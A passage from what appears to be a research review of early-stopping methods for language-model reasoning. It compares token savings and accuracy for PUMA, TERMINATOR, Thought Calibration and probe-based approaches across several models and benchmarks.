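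The audit of PUMA, a method from Min and colleagues, is a cleaner test because the auditors used the original trained detector. A small text model flags steps that repeat earlier ones, and PUMA then forces answers to confirm whether to stop. Min and colleagues report an average saving of 26.2% with no loss of accuracy. In the audit, PUMA lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on GPT-OSS-20B and 15.1 points on Qwen3.5-4B.

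A stopping method can therefore do worse on new models even without being retrained. But PUMA lost much less than TERMINATOR on all five models, and retraining may explain much of that difference. The auditors did not run the original TERMINATOR probes on the models for which Nagle and colleagues built them, so the audit cannot show how much of TERMINATOR's loss came from retraining and how much from the new models.

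### What remains after a forced stop

Models sometimes keep reasoning after the thinking phase is closed. Nguyen and colleagues searched the final responses for new thinking markers and for words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". When they stopped Qwen3.5-4B early in its trace, nearly half of its responses contained these markers or words. The rate peaked at about 20% for Gemma 4 E4B and stayed near zero for GPT-OSS-20B. Words like "actually" can also appear in ordinary answers, so the true rates of continued reasoning may be lower.

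This leftover reasoning uses tokens that early exit was meant to save. It may also help explain how Thought Calibration could do worse than no reasoning on Qwen3.5-4B. Final answers had a limit of 2,048 tokens, and a model that resumes reasoning there may reach the limit before it answers.

Stopping early can also remove the reasoning that supports a correct answer. The auditors had a DeepSeek model score how well each trace supports its final answer, on a scale from 10 to 100. Among correct GPT-OSS-20B answers on GPQA-Diamond, full traces averaged 85.2. The average was 59.9 points lower with TERMINATOR and 18.9 points lower with DEER. For Qwen3.5-9B on the same questions, the average was 2.8 points higher with TERMINATOR than with full traces.

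If the model can recall an answer without working it out, stopping early inevitably leaves a trace with little argument in it. That may be acceptable to someone who wants only the answer, but it is a problem for anyone who reads the trace to check the model's reasoning, and accuracy figures do not measure this loss.

### How much could an ideal rule save?

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, calculated the best possible trade-off between tokens and accuracy for three kinds of decision. They used six models on mathematics, science and programming questions, with 16 traces per question. They cut each trace about every 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers at each cut. Then they chose the best stopping points with full knowledge of the results:

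| What the ideal rule chooses | Token budget needed to match full reasoning | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning or full reasoning, for each question | 71.4% | 73% |
| A token limit for each question | 35.0% | 76% |
| A stopping point for each trace | 14.2% | 81% |

Full reasoning reaches 72.3%. Each kind of decision includes the choices available to the one above it, so the order of the rows is guaranteed and only the size of the gaps is informative. The second row is the best possible result for a probe that reads only the difficulty of the question. Doing better requires a signal that differs between traces for the same question, so the weak signals that Bulut and others found when comparing such traces matter a great deal for early exit.

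The ideal savings are probably overestimated, because picking the best of many noisy success rates favours points that scored well by chance. The average gap between a trace's best point and its end grew from 9.0 to 11.1 percentage points with four answers per cut instead of 16, and some inflation probably remains even with 16.

Guan and colleagues also tested one public method for each of the three kinds of decision, and all of them fell below their ideal curves. The early-exit method, *ThinkBrake*, uses token probabilities. They did not test a probe trained on hidden states from the trace.

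### Deciding before any reasoning

A hidden-state signal could also save tokens by identifying questions that need no reasoning. In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) gave three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 an empty or ready-made thinking phase, then used several methods to choose between answering immediately and reasoning in full. One method was a correctness probe like that of Zhang and colleagues. Others measured the confidence or entropy of a forced answer, or asked a model whether more thinking was needed.

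For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe and forced-answer confidence gave the best trade-offs between accuracy and token use. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe was the best method overall but sometimes did worse than choosing at random. It reduced tokens by 17% on GSM8K and by about 4% on MATH-500, with less than a point of accuracy lost on each. Tan and colleagues picked the thresholds for these figures by hand from the test results, so a user would probably save fewer tokens.

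The probe's scores were also poorly calibrated outside easy mathematics. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the calibration error was 0.13 on MATH-500 but 0.53 on GPQA-Diamond. Tan and colleagues conclude that internal signals are more useful than prompts but unstable across models and tasks. But they count forced-answer probabilities as internal signals, so their conclusion is not specific to hidden states.

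Skipping the thinking phase did not shorten the 32-billion-parameter model's output on MATH-500. The model used 3,550 tokens without the phase and 3,462 with it, apparently because it did its reasoning in the response instead.

### The case for hidden-state rules

Hidden-state rules need access to activations, and Min and colleagues point out that such probes are often specific to one model. Anyone who can read a model's activations can usually also fine-tune it, so training the model to reason less is another alternative to these rules. Dong and colleagues tested AdaptThink-7B, a version of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B trained with reinforcement learning to skip reasoning on easy questions. It used 56.3% fewer tokens on MATH-500 without losing accuracy, while the best stopping rule on the original model saved 24.9%. On MMLU-Pro, AdaptThink saved fewer tokens than a static budget and lost 9.5% of the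 questions.

Even so, the negative results come from a narrow range of probes. HiddenStop is a linear classifier that reads one token at a time, and Dong and colleagues say a stronger method of reading hidden states may do better. Boppana and colleagues' final-answer probe, for example, worked far better when it combined many tokens. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a correctness probe beat measures based on token probabilities, though it had been trained on similar questions.

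The practical advantage of hidden states is clearest when answers are long. A forced answer to a multiple-choice question takes a few tokens, but a program in the audit took about 600 on average. Nguyen and colleagues left methods that compare complete forced answers out of their main programming comparison because they require generating so many tokens. A probe can read the hidden state at any point without making the model write a program.

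Thought Calibration had the highest efficiency score of any method on programming with Gemma 4 E4B, at 0.468 compared with 0.303 for the next best. Its accuracy was 38.7%, down from 41.5% with full reasoning. With the other four models, it scored at most 0.104 on programming, and its accuracy was 5 to 14 points lower than with full reasoning.
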